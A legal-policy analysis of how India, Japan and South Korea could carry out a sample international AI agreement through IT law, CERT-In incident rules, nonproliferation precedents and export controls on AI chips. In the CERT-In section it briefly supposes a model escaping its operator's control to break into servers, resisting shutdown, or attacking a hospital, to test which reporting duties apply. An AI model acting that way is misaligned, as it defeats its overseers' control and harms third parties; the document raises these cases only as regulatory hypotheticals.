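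Suppose an Indian developer trained a model above the sample agreement's limit without a permit and then offered it to the public. Officials might block the service on the ground that the breach harmed India's relations with the other parties. A court might accept this argument if other governments had protested, but it would be weak if the only objection was a missing form. The developer could still use the model internally, because section 69A covers only access by the public.

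### Six hours to report a cyber incident

CERT-In's powers cover far more people than the rules for intermediaries do. Section 70B(6) lets it call for information from service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and "any other person", according to Mondaq's *An Overview on the CERT-In Cyber Security Directions 2022*. A developer that handles only its own data is therefore still subject to these powers.

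CERT-In used this power on 28 April 2022 to issue *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. Companies, data centres and government bodies must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. Previously they only had to report "within a reasonable time", as Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours* notes. The annex lists 20 types of incident, up from 11, according to Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*.

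The list includes suspicious activity affecting machine-learning systems. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the duty applies regardless of how serious an incident is or whether it does harm. A company may even have to report a fake copy of its mobile app.

If a model escaped its operator's control and broke into another company's servers, both companies would probably have to tell CERT-In within six hours of finding out. If it stayed on the developer's own computers but resisted attempts to shut it down, the developer could argue that there had been no attack, although the term "suspicious activity" might cover the resistance. If the model gave a user detailed help with a biological weapon, the cyber rules would probably not apply, because the developer's computers would have worked normally.

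The directions also require data centres and cloud providers to keep customer records, including the dates and purpose of hire, for at least five years. CERT-In could use these records to learn who had rented a large number of chips, but they would not show how much compute a training run had used.

CERT-In might go further and direct developers to report large training runs. One of its functions under section 70B is to forecast cyber security incidents, and a model trained with enough compute may be able to find and exploit weaknesses that earlier models could not. This is the most promising basis in existing law for the agreement's first duty. Such a direction could be challenged, however, because CERT-In can give directions only to carry out its cyber security functions, and the agreement covers other risks.

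The same reasoning would not support requiring permits for training, because a general ban on training without CERT-In's consent would not be a response to any incident. CERT-In can take emergency measures during an incident, however, so it could probably order a developer to disconnect a model that was attacking a hospital.

Companies have reason to take the directions seriously. According to Lexplosion, Parliament raised the maximum fine for withholding information from CERT-In from 100,000 rupees to 10 million, a little over 100,000 dollars. MeitY (2023) confirmed in the gazette that the change took effect on 30 November 2023. Lexplosion also says the amendment removed the one-year prison term, but that is probably wrong, because Parliament appears to have changed only the amount of the fine.

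### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry briefly tried to introduce a permit for AI. It told intermediaries and platforms in an advisory that they needed the government's explicit permission before making under-tested or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and that they had to label these models as possibly unreliable and report within 15 days on what they had done. Google's chatbot Gemini had recently given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister said broke the law.

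Start-ups and investors objected. On 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that no longer required permission or a report but still required labels.

The ministry announced the permit requirement without a consultation or a gazette notification. It set no criteria for permission, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. It presented the advisory as an application of the due diligence rules for intermediaries, but neither those rules nor the Act mentions permission to release a model. Any company that challenged the requirement in court would have had a strong case. The requirement also applied only to releasing models, so even a lawful version would not have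 covered training.

### The draft rule on binding advisories

Two years later the ministry proposed to give its advisories legal force. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), a notice dated 30 March, set out a draft rule 3(4) and allowed comments until 14 April. Intermediaries would have to comply with any clarification, advisory, direction, code of practice or similar document that the ministry issued in writing about their duties under the rules. Those that refused could lose their safe harbour.

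The draft offers some protection against another advisory like the one in March 2024. Each advisory would have to name its legal basis, specify which intermediaries it covered and what they had to do, and be consistent with the Act and the rules. An advisory requiring permission to release a model would be inconsistent with them, because neither contains such a requirement. But the ministry would judge its own advisories first, and a platform that disagreed would have to risk its safe harbour while it waited for a court to rule.

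A more basic objection is that the proposed rule 3(4) would let the ministry add duties through letters that are neither published in the gazette nor put before Parliament. Section 79 protects intermediaries that follow guidelines the government has prescribed, which normally means rules that have gone through both steps. MeitY describes the proposal as "clarificatory and procedural", which would be accurate only if the ministry never used an advisory to add anything new.

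The rule was still a draft on 22 August 2026. An official then told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

### How far rules can go

As well as barring Parliament from delegating its essential functions, Indian courts strike down rules that go beyond their parent statute.

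The Supreme Court enforced the limit on delegation in Hamdard Dawakhana v Union of India (1960). Parliament had banned advertisements claiming that medicines could treat certain diseases and let the government add diseases to the list. The court struck down that power because Parliament had given no principle for choosing the diseases. A future AI act that let the government list "dangerous" models without defining the term could have the same defect. Parliament could avoid it by setting out what makes a model dangerous and leaving only the compute threshold to a rule.

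In Kunal Kamra v Union of India (2024), the Bombay High Court ruled on an April 2023 amendment to the IT rules. The amendment let a government unit label online content about the Union government's business "fake or false or misleading", and platforms that left such content up risked losing their safe harbour. Kamra, a political comedian, challenged the amendment together with press and magazine associations.

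Two judges disagreed in January 2024, so the case went to a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, who decided against the government on 20 September. He found that the rule went beyond the Act and violated the constitutional rights to equality, to free speech and to carry on a business. He also considered its key words too vague and thought the threat of losing safe harbour would make platforms remove lawful content.

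The ruling treats the loss of safe harbour as a real restriction that the government must be able to justify under the Act, although the government had argued that platforms remained free to keep the content and defend it in court. A rule that withdrew safe harbour from companies hosting models trained without a permit would be open to challenge for the same reason, because the Act contains no policy on training that such a rule could carry out.

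In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by X, the social network, to a government portal for sending takedown notices. Section 79(3)(b) of the Act expressly provides for such notices, so the government had a stronger legal basis than in the Kamra case. The advisory of March 2024 had a weaker legal basis than either measure because it was not a rule.

### From no new law to a planned one

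The government has considered replacing the Act for several years. In March 2023 Chandrasekhar presented plans for a Digital India Act, which would have regulated high-risk AI systems among many other subjects, but the government has never introduced a bill. Everything TMT's undated legal guide, *Information Technology Act, 2000*, reports that officials expected a bill to take time even to reach Parliament.

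On 5 November 2025 the IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines, which contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. The guidelines are voluntary and rely on existing laws. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, which could be used for the agreement's incident reports if the government later made reporting compulsory. In December the government told the upper house that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

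The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, changed this position in October 2026. On 8 October he said it was time for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the paper's planned subjects, including safety, deepfakes, harm to users, cyber security and psychological disorders. Vaishnaw wanted industry to take the main responsibility for these risks and thought that law alone could not control AI. On 23 October he said that the risks now warranted a law, but said only that the paper would come in the next few weeks. EconoTimes notes that he did not explain the change.

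The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. The ministry may be rewriting the paper to deal with those models, which could make it more relevant to the sample agreement. None of the subjects Vaishnaw listed in October requires controls on training.

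### The sample agreement under the Information Technology Act

| Duty | Present law | Possible by rule or direction | Needs an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | No routine duty; CERT-In can demand information related to cyber security | Perhaps a CERT-In direction, if it is limited to cyber risks | Reports for all the agreement's purposes; clear permission to send trade secrets abroad |
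| Report serious incidents | Cyber incidents within six hours | A longer list of AI incidents that affect computer security | Incidents unrelated to cyber security; rules on how prosecutors may use the reports |
| Train above the limit only with a permit | None | None | The whole permit system |
| Admit international inspectors | None | None | A right to enter private premises |

India could therefore implement part of the incident duty immediately, and could try to obtain some training reports without waiting for Parliament. The rest would need an act, which Parliament could pass under Article 253. India's export control list, SCOMET, does not fill the gap because it covers technology that leaves the country, not training within it.

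Reporting conditions in contracts for subsidised computing would help little in the meantime unless the agreement's thresholds were low. The New Indian Express reported that the government expected to need 10,000 AI chips and was starting with a tender for 5,000 under a five-year supply agreement. At the chip speed assumed in the South Korean example, 5,000 chips training a single model would take about 580 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

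## What India's nonproliferation record shows about carrying out agreements

India has carried out most of the arms-control duties it has accepted, but it has sometimes taken years to extend them to private companies. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the act that applied it to Indian chemical companies took effect in July 2005. The government can act much faster under powers it already has. In autumn 2025, a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips took effect 30 days after the government announced it. India has also refused to join some treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

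### Refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China can keep their nuclear weapons because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must never acquire such weapons and must accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

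India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. India also had security reasons, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test its first nuclear weapon two years later. India exploded its own device in 1974, too late to join the treaty as a nuclear power.

India also rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, even though it bans test explosions by every member, so unequal duties cannot be the whole explanation. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and that states with advanced arsenals could keep improving them without explosions.

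India has also joined unequal arrangements that benefit it. Between 2016 and 2018 it entered three of the four main export control groups, in which a limited number of states coordinate lists of sensitive goods. In 2016 it applied to join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although other states had created that group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. China has opposed its entry, partly because India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India seems to object less to unequal rules in general than to rules that put it permanently in the weaker group.

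The sample agreement gives every party the same duties. If its annex instead let developers that had already trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP continue without permits, while newcomers had to apply, India would probably refuse, because this would work much like the 1967 cut-off. India might also oppose a uniform limit that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

### Carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention

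The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members and requires members that have them to destroy them. India signed it on 14 January 1993, the day after it opened for signature, and ratified it in September 1996, before the United States or Russia. India had previously denied having chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared more than 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. It finished destroying the stockpile in 2009.

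The government could destroy its own stockpile without an act of Parliament, but it needed one to impose duties on companies. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Six days later, the government issued an executive resolution creating a national authority to oversee India's treaty duties, according to the authority's website. The implementing act became law on 26 August 2000, but the government did not bring most of it into force until 1 July 2005. India therefore went more than eight years after the convention took effect without a dedicated statute in force to make companies comply.

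Many other members were late too. In October 2003 the members agreed that every member should have the necessary laws by November 2005, which may explain why the Indian government finally acted in the summer of 2005. Even then it left out sections 18 and 39, according to India Code, the official database of statutes. Section 18 requires companies that handle certain chemicals to register.

Section 3 of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* would be a useful model for the sample agreement. It gives the parts of the convention reproduced in the Act's schedule the force of law, even if another Indian law conflicts with them. If the convention's members amend those parts, the government can update the schedule by notification.

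Changes to the rest of the act still need a vote. In 2012 Parliament had to pass another act, partly so that central government officers outside the national authority could serve as enforcement officers. Section 4 of the original act also lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on security or economic grounds, a right the convention does not give it. India has therefore complied more fully in practice than its statute requires.

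### The 2005 Act on weapons of mass destruction

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires all states to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related goods and technology. India complained that the Council was legislating for the world, but it enacted its own Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act in June 2005, about 13 months after the resolution.

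India also had reason to hurry because it wanted nuclear and space technology from the United States, which expected tighter export controls in return. In July 2005 the two governments announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. India's quick passage of the 2005 Act is therefore weak evidence that it would respond as quickly to an international demand when it had nothing to gain.

The Act also supports controls on unlisted exports. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), the commerce ministry agency that issues most licences for sensitive exports, explains this power in its *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026). An exporter may need a licence if DGFT has warned it in writing about an item, or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe that the item could end up in weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military use. Suppose a Bengaluru developer knew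 that a foreign customer wanted its model for designing a nerve agent. The developer could break the law by sending the model without a licence, even though no list mentions AI models.

Parliament amended the Act in 2022 to ban the financing of prohibited activities and let the government freeze the money involved. The government cited UN sanctions and the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that deals with money laundering. The Task Force adopted its standard on financing these weapons in 2012. The lower house passed the bill on 6 April, a day after the government introduced it, and the upper house passed it on 1 August.

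### How India changes its export control list

India's export control list is called SCOMET, short for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies. The government published its first such list in 1995 and introduced SCOMET in 2001. In 2010 Parliament added a chapter on these controls to the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act 1992.

The government can change the list by notification. DGFT's *Notification on Revision of SCOMET List* (2025), issued on 23 September 2025 under sections 3, 5 and 14A of that act, took effect on 23 October. According to *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025) by ELP, an Indian law firm, the 30-day gap was meant to give businesses time to adapt. The 2024 revision allowed the same period.

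India used this power to prepare to join the export control groups. It had committed to the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines years before joining in June 2016. To join the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, it had to add many more entries to its control list. In April 2017 DGFT's *Notification No. 05* (2017) filled the empty munitions category and created a new category that included electronics, computers and telecommunications. India joined the arrangement in December 2017. It also aligned its chemical and biological controls with those of the Australia Group before joining it in January 2018.

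These groups are not treaties, and their members decide individually which exports to license. India copied their rules to gain the status and easier access to technology that came with membership. The episode shows that Indian officials can adopt a long technical list quickly when the government sees a benefit.

An inter-ministerial group normally meets once a month to consider licence applications, and its members try to comment within 30 days. They examine the customer's credentials, the declared use and the risk that terrorists could obtain the item. Officials could assess permits for AI training in a similar way, but this group has authority only over exports.

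### AI chips, software and model weights

DGFT's *SCOMET List* (2025) now covers advanced AI chips. Category 7, which was empty until October 2025, includes integrated circuits with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more, and computers that contain them. The formula is:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives roughly 15,800. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion, which gives 4,992, below the threshold.

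A mistake in one of the list's technical notes makes the A100's position less certain. The note gives 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as one way to meet the threshold, but that works out to only 4,800, and the correct figure is 375 trillion. The American rules use a threshold of 4,800, so the Indian drafters probably adapted an American example and updated only part of it. The formula should prevail, but an exporter of A100s would be wise to ask DGFT first.

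The list also covers some chipmaking machines and the technology for making chips with an advanced transistor design. It does not cover imports, so a company in Hyderabad can import 10,000 H100s and train a model on them without a SCOMET licence. The company probably doesn't need a licence to let a foreign customer use those chips over the internet either, because the chips stay in India.

Category 7 has no entry for AI models or their weights. Its software entries cover certain chipmaking equipment, the analysis of chip layouts and quantum computing. But the munitions category includes software specially designed for offensive military cyber operations, so a model built for that purpose would need a licence. A general-purpose chatbot that could also break into computers would probably not need one, unless the exporter had reason to suspect military or weapons use.

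The government could add model weights by notification, since the foreign trade act allows controls for national security and foreign policy. But a general note excludes software already in the public domain. Unless the government changed that note, a developer could avoid the control by publishing its weights for anyone to download.

### The nuclear liability law

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (1997) makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable to the victims of an accident. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone deliberately caused the damage. India signed the convention in October 2010 and ratified it in February 2016.

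India's own law, which Parliament passed in 2010 shortly before India signed, was tougher on suppliers. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) explains that section 17(b) let operators recover compensation from suppliers for defective equipment or poor service, even if the supplier had not intended harm. Section 46 left open claims under other laws. Members of Parliament had pressed for strong supplier liability after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant owned mainly by an American company killed thousands of people. In June 2010 a court had given former managers of the plant only two-year sentences, which renewed public anger.

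The government insisted that its law complied with the convention, but foreign reactor companies stayed away. According to *Back in Play*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, a 2015 insurance pool failed to reassure them, largely because of its cost and the remaining liability.

Parliament replaced the law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. The act limits claims against suppliers to the two cases in the convention. PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025* notes that the act also replaced the operator's liability cap of 15 billion rupees for larger reactors with caps of 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on reactor capacity. The government can revise the caps without amending the main provisions.

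The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers* objected that makers of defective equipment would escape responsibility and that victims could no longer go to the civil courts. The first objection has some merit, because operators now have to negotiate for a protection the law used to give them.

For almost ten years, India belonged to a convention that its statute arguably contradicted. The main consequence was the loss of potential investment, and no other party forced India to change the law. The same could happen with the sample agreement. Parliament might, for example, exempt state-backed laboratories from the permit duty, and the other parties could do little unless they controlled something India wanted.

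### Statutes, notifications and delay

| Commitment or measure | Starting point | Indian legal change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed January 1993; ratified September 1996 | Act mostly in force July 2005 | 12 years from signature |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Adopted April 2004 | Act became law June 2005 | 13 months |
| Standard on weapons financing | Adopted February 2012 | Parliament passed the amendment August 2022 | 10 years |
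| Nuclear compensation convention | Signed October 2010; ratified February 2016 | Replacement act became law December 2025 | 15 years from signature |
| Export controls on AI chips | Notified September 2025 | In force October 2025 | 30 days |

The table may exaggerate how much faster India acts by notification than by statute, because the last row starts when the government announced its decision, whereas the others include the years it spent deciding. Parliament can also be very quick. Oak and Budhwar record that the government introduced the SHANTI bill on 15 December 2025, both houses had passed it by 18 December, and the president signed it on 20 December.

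Notifications can also be slow. The government needed only a notification to bring the chemical weapons act into force, but took almost five years to issue one. The SHANTI Act has had a similar problem. Oak and Budhwar write that it came into force with the president's assent, but Chambers' *Nuclear Energy Act* says it takes effect on dates the government chooses by notification. Chambers is probably right, but either way, private companies could not obtain licences. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted none because it was still drafting the rules (Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026)). It published draft rules on 14 August and accepted comments until 4 September (World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026)).

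SCOMET notifications take effect quickly partly because India has had a licensing system for decades, with staff and procedures that exporters know. A notification under a new AI act would have none of these at first. The government could create a national AI agency by executive resolution within days, as it did for chemical weapons, but developers might have no duties to it for years.

### How far weapons treaties resemble an AI agreement

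The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the sample agreement. It applies to ordinary factories as well as weapons plants, sets quantity thresholds above which companies must report, and allows international inspections. Many of the chemicals it covers, like large AI models, have both civilian and military uses.

But the convention bans a weapon that had little commercial value, while the sample agreement would restrict a product that governments and companies want to develop. Chemical companies also had a reason to support the convention, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. An AI agreement could offer a similar incentive by making it easier for members to buy advanced chips. Without such an incentive, the nuclear liability case may be a better guide to how India would behave.

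The SHANTI Act offers a better template for training permits. It sets up a licensing system with a statutory regulator, penalties and appeals, but exempts most nuclear research and development. An AI act with the same exemption would not carry out the permit duty, because training a model is part of developing it.

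## Export controls in Japan and South Korea as a fast route

Japan and South Korea can restrict exports by amending a list of controlled items, without a vote in parliament. In 2023 Japan's economy ministry published draft controls on 23 types of chip-making equipment, and they took effect less than four months later. The same powers cover AI chips and some technology, and Japan could probably extend them to foreign customers who rent chips in its data centres. The powers do not cover a domestic company that trains a model on chips it already has.

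### Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

The Act dates from 1949 and leaves most of the detail to the executive. Articles 48 (goods) and 25 (technology) require exporters to get a licence from the economy minister for items that the Cabinet has listed as a risk to international peace and security. *What Is Japan's Export Trade Control Order?* (Ryuta Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from an export compliance company, explains that Cabinet orders name the categories, a ministry ordinance sets the technical thresholds, and circulars explain the terms. Once a category exists, the ministry can add products to it without going back to the Cabinet.

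Exporters may also need a licence for unlisted goods if they know, or the ministry warns them, that a customer may use the goods for weapons. In April 2025, a Cabinet order extended these warnings, starting that October, to exports to 27 friendly countries because buyers there might pass the goods on.

Article 48(3) of the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949; English text from Japanese Law Translation) separately lets the minister require approval for exports so that Japan can carry out a treaty or other international agreement. The government uses this power for endangered species, mercury and ozone-depleting chemicals, and in January 2026 it added carbon dioxide exported for storage under the seabed. Article 52 allows similar approvals for imports. Article 51 lets the minister suspend shipments of particular goods for up to a month if the need is especially urgent.

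This Act has heavy penalties, unlike the AI Promotion Act. The most serious violations carry up to ten years in prison, and companies can be fined up to 1 billion yen. The minister can also ban a violator from exporting for up to three years, which could cost a large manufacturer far more than the fine.

### Transfers inside Japan

Article 25 applies when a resident of Japan gives listed technology to a non-resident, even if they work in the same building. Foreign engineers generally become residents when they start work at an office in Japan, or after six months in the country. Companies could then share listed technology with them freely, regardless of their ties abroad.

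The ministry narrowed this gap on 1 May 2022 by changing a circular. Employers may now need a licence to share listed technology with a resident, including a Japanese citizen, who:

- works under contract for a foreign government or company;
- receives a large part of their income from a foreign government; or
- acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

For example, a Tokyo university might need a licence to give the design of an advanced AI chip to a researcher who also works for a foreign company. It would not need one to let the same researcher copy the weights of a general-purpose model, because the export control list does not mention model weights.

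### South Korea's strategic items notice

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act works similarly. Exporters need a licence for the strategic goods, software and technology listed in a trade ministry notice. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, three authorities license different kinds of item, and the government updates the list every year. Giving listed technology to a foreigner inside South Korea can also count as an export. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of five times the value of the goods, according to Kim in *Martial Arts and Software Strategic Items Export Control System Briefing Session Held*, a translated news report on a trade association event.

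Article 11 of the Act is more useful for a treaty. It lets the government restrict or ban exports and imports of goods and some services to comply with treaty obligations, according to *Sanctions 2025*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025). Once the National Assembly had consented to the sample agreement and the government had promulgated it, the ministry could restrict trade in AI chips without a new statute.

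Article 5 could also help South Korea enforce the agreement against other states. In the English text published by FAO, the UN food agency, it lets the minister restrict trade with a country that fails to respect South Korea's rights under a treaty. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so other states would take a threat to stop shipments seriously.

The ministry can act quickly. On 12 August 2019 it announced that it would remove Japan from its list of trusted destinations. It allowed 20 days for comments, and the change took effect on 18 September, 37 days after the announcement. Japan had moved faster that July, when it announced stricter licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed and applied it three days later.

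South Korea has also given itself more freedom to act alone. The Chambers guide reports that a July 2024 amendment to the Act's enforcement decree created a legal basis for export controls that no international group had agreed on, although the government had not yet used it.

### Controls that follow non-binding agreements

Most entries on both lists come from the four main export control groups, three of which India has joined. Of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for computing, and its members decide by consensus what to control.

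Because the arrangement creates no duties under international law, neither the Diet nor the National Assembly had to approve it as a treaty. Both governments implemented its lists under powers their parliaments had already granted. Governments could agree on a common list of AI chips in the same way, without needing parliamentary approval under the Ohira principles or Article 60 of the South Korean Constitution.

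Wassenaar's consensus rule is a weakness, however, because Russia is a member and can block new entries, so smaller groups of allies have agreed on some controls among themselves. The Japanese ministry's summary of its 2025 list changes describes them as coordinated with other countries and attributes only some to Wassenaar and similar groups.

### The trade fair ruling of 1969

A non-binding agreement can guide what a government puts on its export control list, but it cannot itself restrict an exporter. The Tokyo District Court established this in a dispute over an industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai. The organisers applied in November 1968 to send about 1,000 products to China. In January 1969 the ministry refused 19 because they were on the list of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to communist countries. COCOM was informal, and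 its 15 members made secret oral agreements.

The organisers sued the state for 1 million yen. At the time, the Act allowed the ministry to restrict exports only to protect the balance of payments and the sound development of trade and the economy. The government accepted that COCOM's decisions were not a treaty, but argued that ignoring them would damage the economy because the United States and others might withhold technology or close their markets to Japanese goods.

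The court rejected this argument on 8 July 1969. In its judgment, published by Courts of Japan, it treated the freedom to export as part of the constitutional freedom to do business. The ministry could limit that freedom only for purely and directly economic reasons, and slowing the military growth of communist states was not one. To follow COCOM, the government needed a law with that purpose. The court still awarded the organisers no money, because the law had been unsettled and the minister had not been negligent in following the government's usual interpretation.

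Nomos Corporation, a Washington consultancy, found that the ministry continued to apply COCOM's rules after the ruling and that exporters rarely objected. The Diet changed the Act only in 1987, after Toshiba Machine had illegally sold precision machine tools to the Soviet Union. The amendment added international peace and security to Articles 25 and 48 as a reason for controls, and raised the maximum prison term from three years to five.

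An entry for AI chips now has a sound legal basis if the government can connect it to peace and security. Military use, cyberattacks and loss of control over a powerful model would probably qualify, but protecting Japanese developers from foreign competition would not.

### The 2023 controls on chip-making equipment

Japan's controls of 2023 show how quickly an understanding between allies can become a duty for companies.

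| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China |
| Late January 2023 | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reach an understanding, according to press reports |
| 31 March 2023 | The Japanese ministry publishes a draft ordinance |
| 29 April 2023 | The comment period ends |
| 23 May 2023 | The ministry issues the final rules |
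| 23 July 2023 | Exporters need licences |

The process took about six months from the understanding and 114 days from the draft. More than half of those 114 days were a notice period for companies, which Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023) describes as a two-month public awareness period.

The 23 items include 11 for depositing thin films, four for lithography, and three each for cleaning and etching, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune says the rules apply to every destination. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) says the rules followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands on restricting exports to China.

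The ministry extended export controls to more chip-making machines by amending only its own ordinance. This was enough because the Cabinet had already listed chip-making equipment as a category. A new category would have needed a Cabinet order too. Chinascope's *Japan Officially Introduced Export Control Measures for Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary of a Chinese newspaper report, wrongly describes the change as an amendment to the Act.

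Japan has moved faster when it wanted to. On 2 October 2026 it announced a ban on exports of goods that support Russia's industrial base. Hamamoto records that a related Cabinet order appeared on 9 October and took effect a week later.

### AI chips on the 2025 and 2026 lists

Japan added advanced AI chips to its list in 2025. The Cabinet issued its order on 28 March, the ministry followed with its ordinance on 3 April, and the controls took effect on 28 May. The entry, set out in the economy ministry's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), covered chips that met two conditions:

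1. a total processing performance of at least 6,000, the threshold that India adopted later that year;
2. a combined data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory.

The second condition left a loophole for Nvidia's H800 chip, which the company had designed for China with slower connections to stay below a similar American limit. The H800 has a processing performance of about 15,800, but its connections total roughly 530 gigabytes per second, so the 2025 entry did not cover it.

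The ministry rewrote the entry, effective 14 February 2026. Judging by the ministry's slides, the revision appears to drop the transfer rate and keep the performance threshold, so an exporter would now need a licence for the H800. The slides also show new controls on some programmable chips, but none on model weights or cloud computing. In October 2026 the ministry published a draft that would change the electronics category again, but as of late November Hamamoto's guide gave no date for its adoption.

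Japan makes few AI chips, so the entry mainly stops traders from re-exporting imported ones. Japan's controls on equipment probably matter more to AI development abroad, because chipmakers in many countries depend on Japanese machines.

South Korea's list follows the international groups more closely. It controls powerful computers under Wassenaar's general entry, which rates them by how fast they calculate with 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, so this measure is a poor guide to how useful a computer is for training.

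### Model weights and rented chips

Adding model weights to Japan's list would be harder than adding a chip. Article 25 of the Act controls only technology for designing, making or using particular goods. A model built to design missile parts might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not, so the Diet might have to amend the Act before the government could list the chatbot's weights.

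As in India, a developer could avoid a control on weights by publishing them, because Japan exempts technology that is already public and transfers made in order to publish technology. Removing the exemption would require licences for much of open-source AI research, and officials could not recall copies already downloaded. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights. It abandoned the whole rule in May.

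Rented chips are easier to regulate. When a data centre in Osaka rents chips to a developer in Singapore, no goods leave Japan, so Article 48 does not apply. But Article 25(6) lets the government require permission for services to non-residents if unrestricted trade would prevent Japan from performing a treaty or contributing to international peace efforts. Japan used this power in 2022 to stop firms from providing accounting and consulting services to Russia. The government could probably use the same power to require permission for any training run by a foreign customer that exceeds the sample agreement's limit.

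The ministry could also ask for reports. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese industry body for export controls, describes how the ministry used Article 55-8 to make companies report before signing certain contracts that would transfer listed sensitive technologies abroad. The ministry proposed this duty in September 2024 and applied it from 30 December. The list began with 15 technologies, such as know-how for making advanced capacitors. The ministry added storage batteries and others in June 2025 and planned to add more in January 2026. A similar notice might require data centres to report large rentals to foreign customers.

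### Reaching training at home

Neither country's export controls apply when a domestic developer trains a model at home for domestic users. Import controls could cover some of this training indirectly. Japan imports most of its AI chips, and Article 52 allows the government to require approval for imports in order to carry out a treaty. The ministry might approve a large shipment only if the buyer promised to report its training runs and to seek permission before exceeding the agreed limit. South Korea could try the same under Article 11.

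A developer could object that the import approval was really a permit for training. Japan's Supreme Court struck down the ban on online medicine sales because the statute did not clearly authorise it, and the 1969 trade fair ruling also took a narrow view of the ministry's powers. The government would have a better argument now than in 1969 because the Act now mentions treaties. But import approvals would not cover chips that companies already owned, and a developer that rented chips from the importer would have made no promise to the ministry.

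| Duty | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Perhaps for foreign customers who rent chips; domestic runs only through import conditions | Only through import conditions |
| Report serious incidents | No general duty | No general duty |
| Train above the limit only with a permit | Perhaps for foreign customers; domestic runs only through import conditions | Only through import conditions |
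| Admit international inspectors | No; Japanese officials can inspect exporters | No; South Korean officials can inspect exporters |

### Objections

China called the 2023 controls an abuse of export controls and a serious departure from free trade. World trade rules generally forbid export and import bans but allow some exceptions for national security. An AI agreement would not automatically qualify for an exception, particularly if a state applied it only to rivals. South Korea made a similar complaint about Japan's 2019 controls on chemicals, which Seoul saw as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. South Korea began a case at the World Trade Organization and withdrew it only in 2023, when Japan relaxed the controls.

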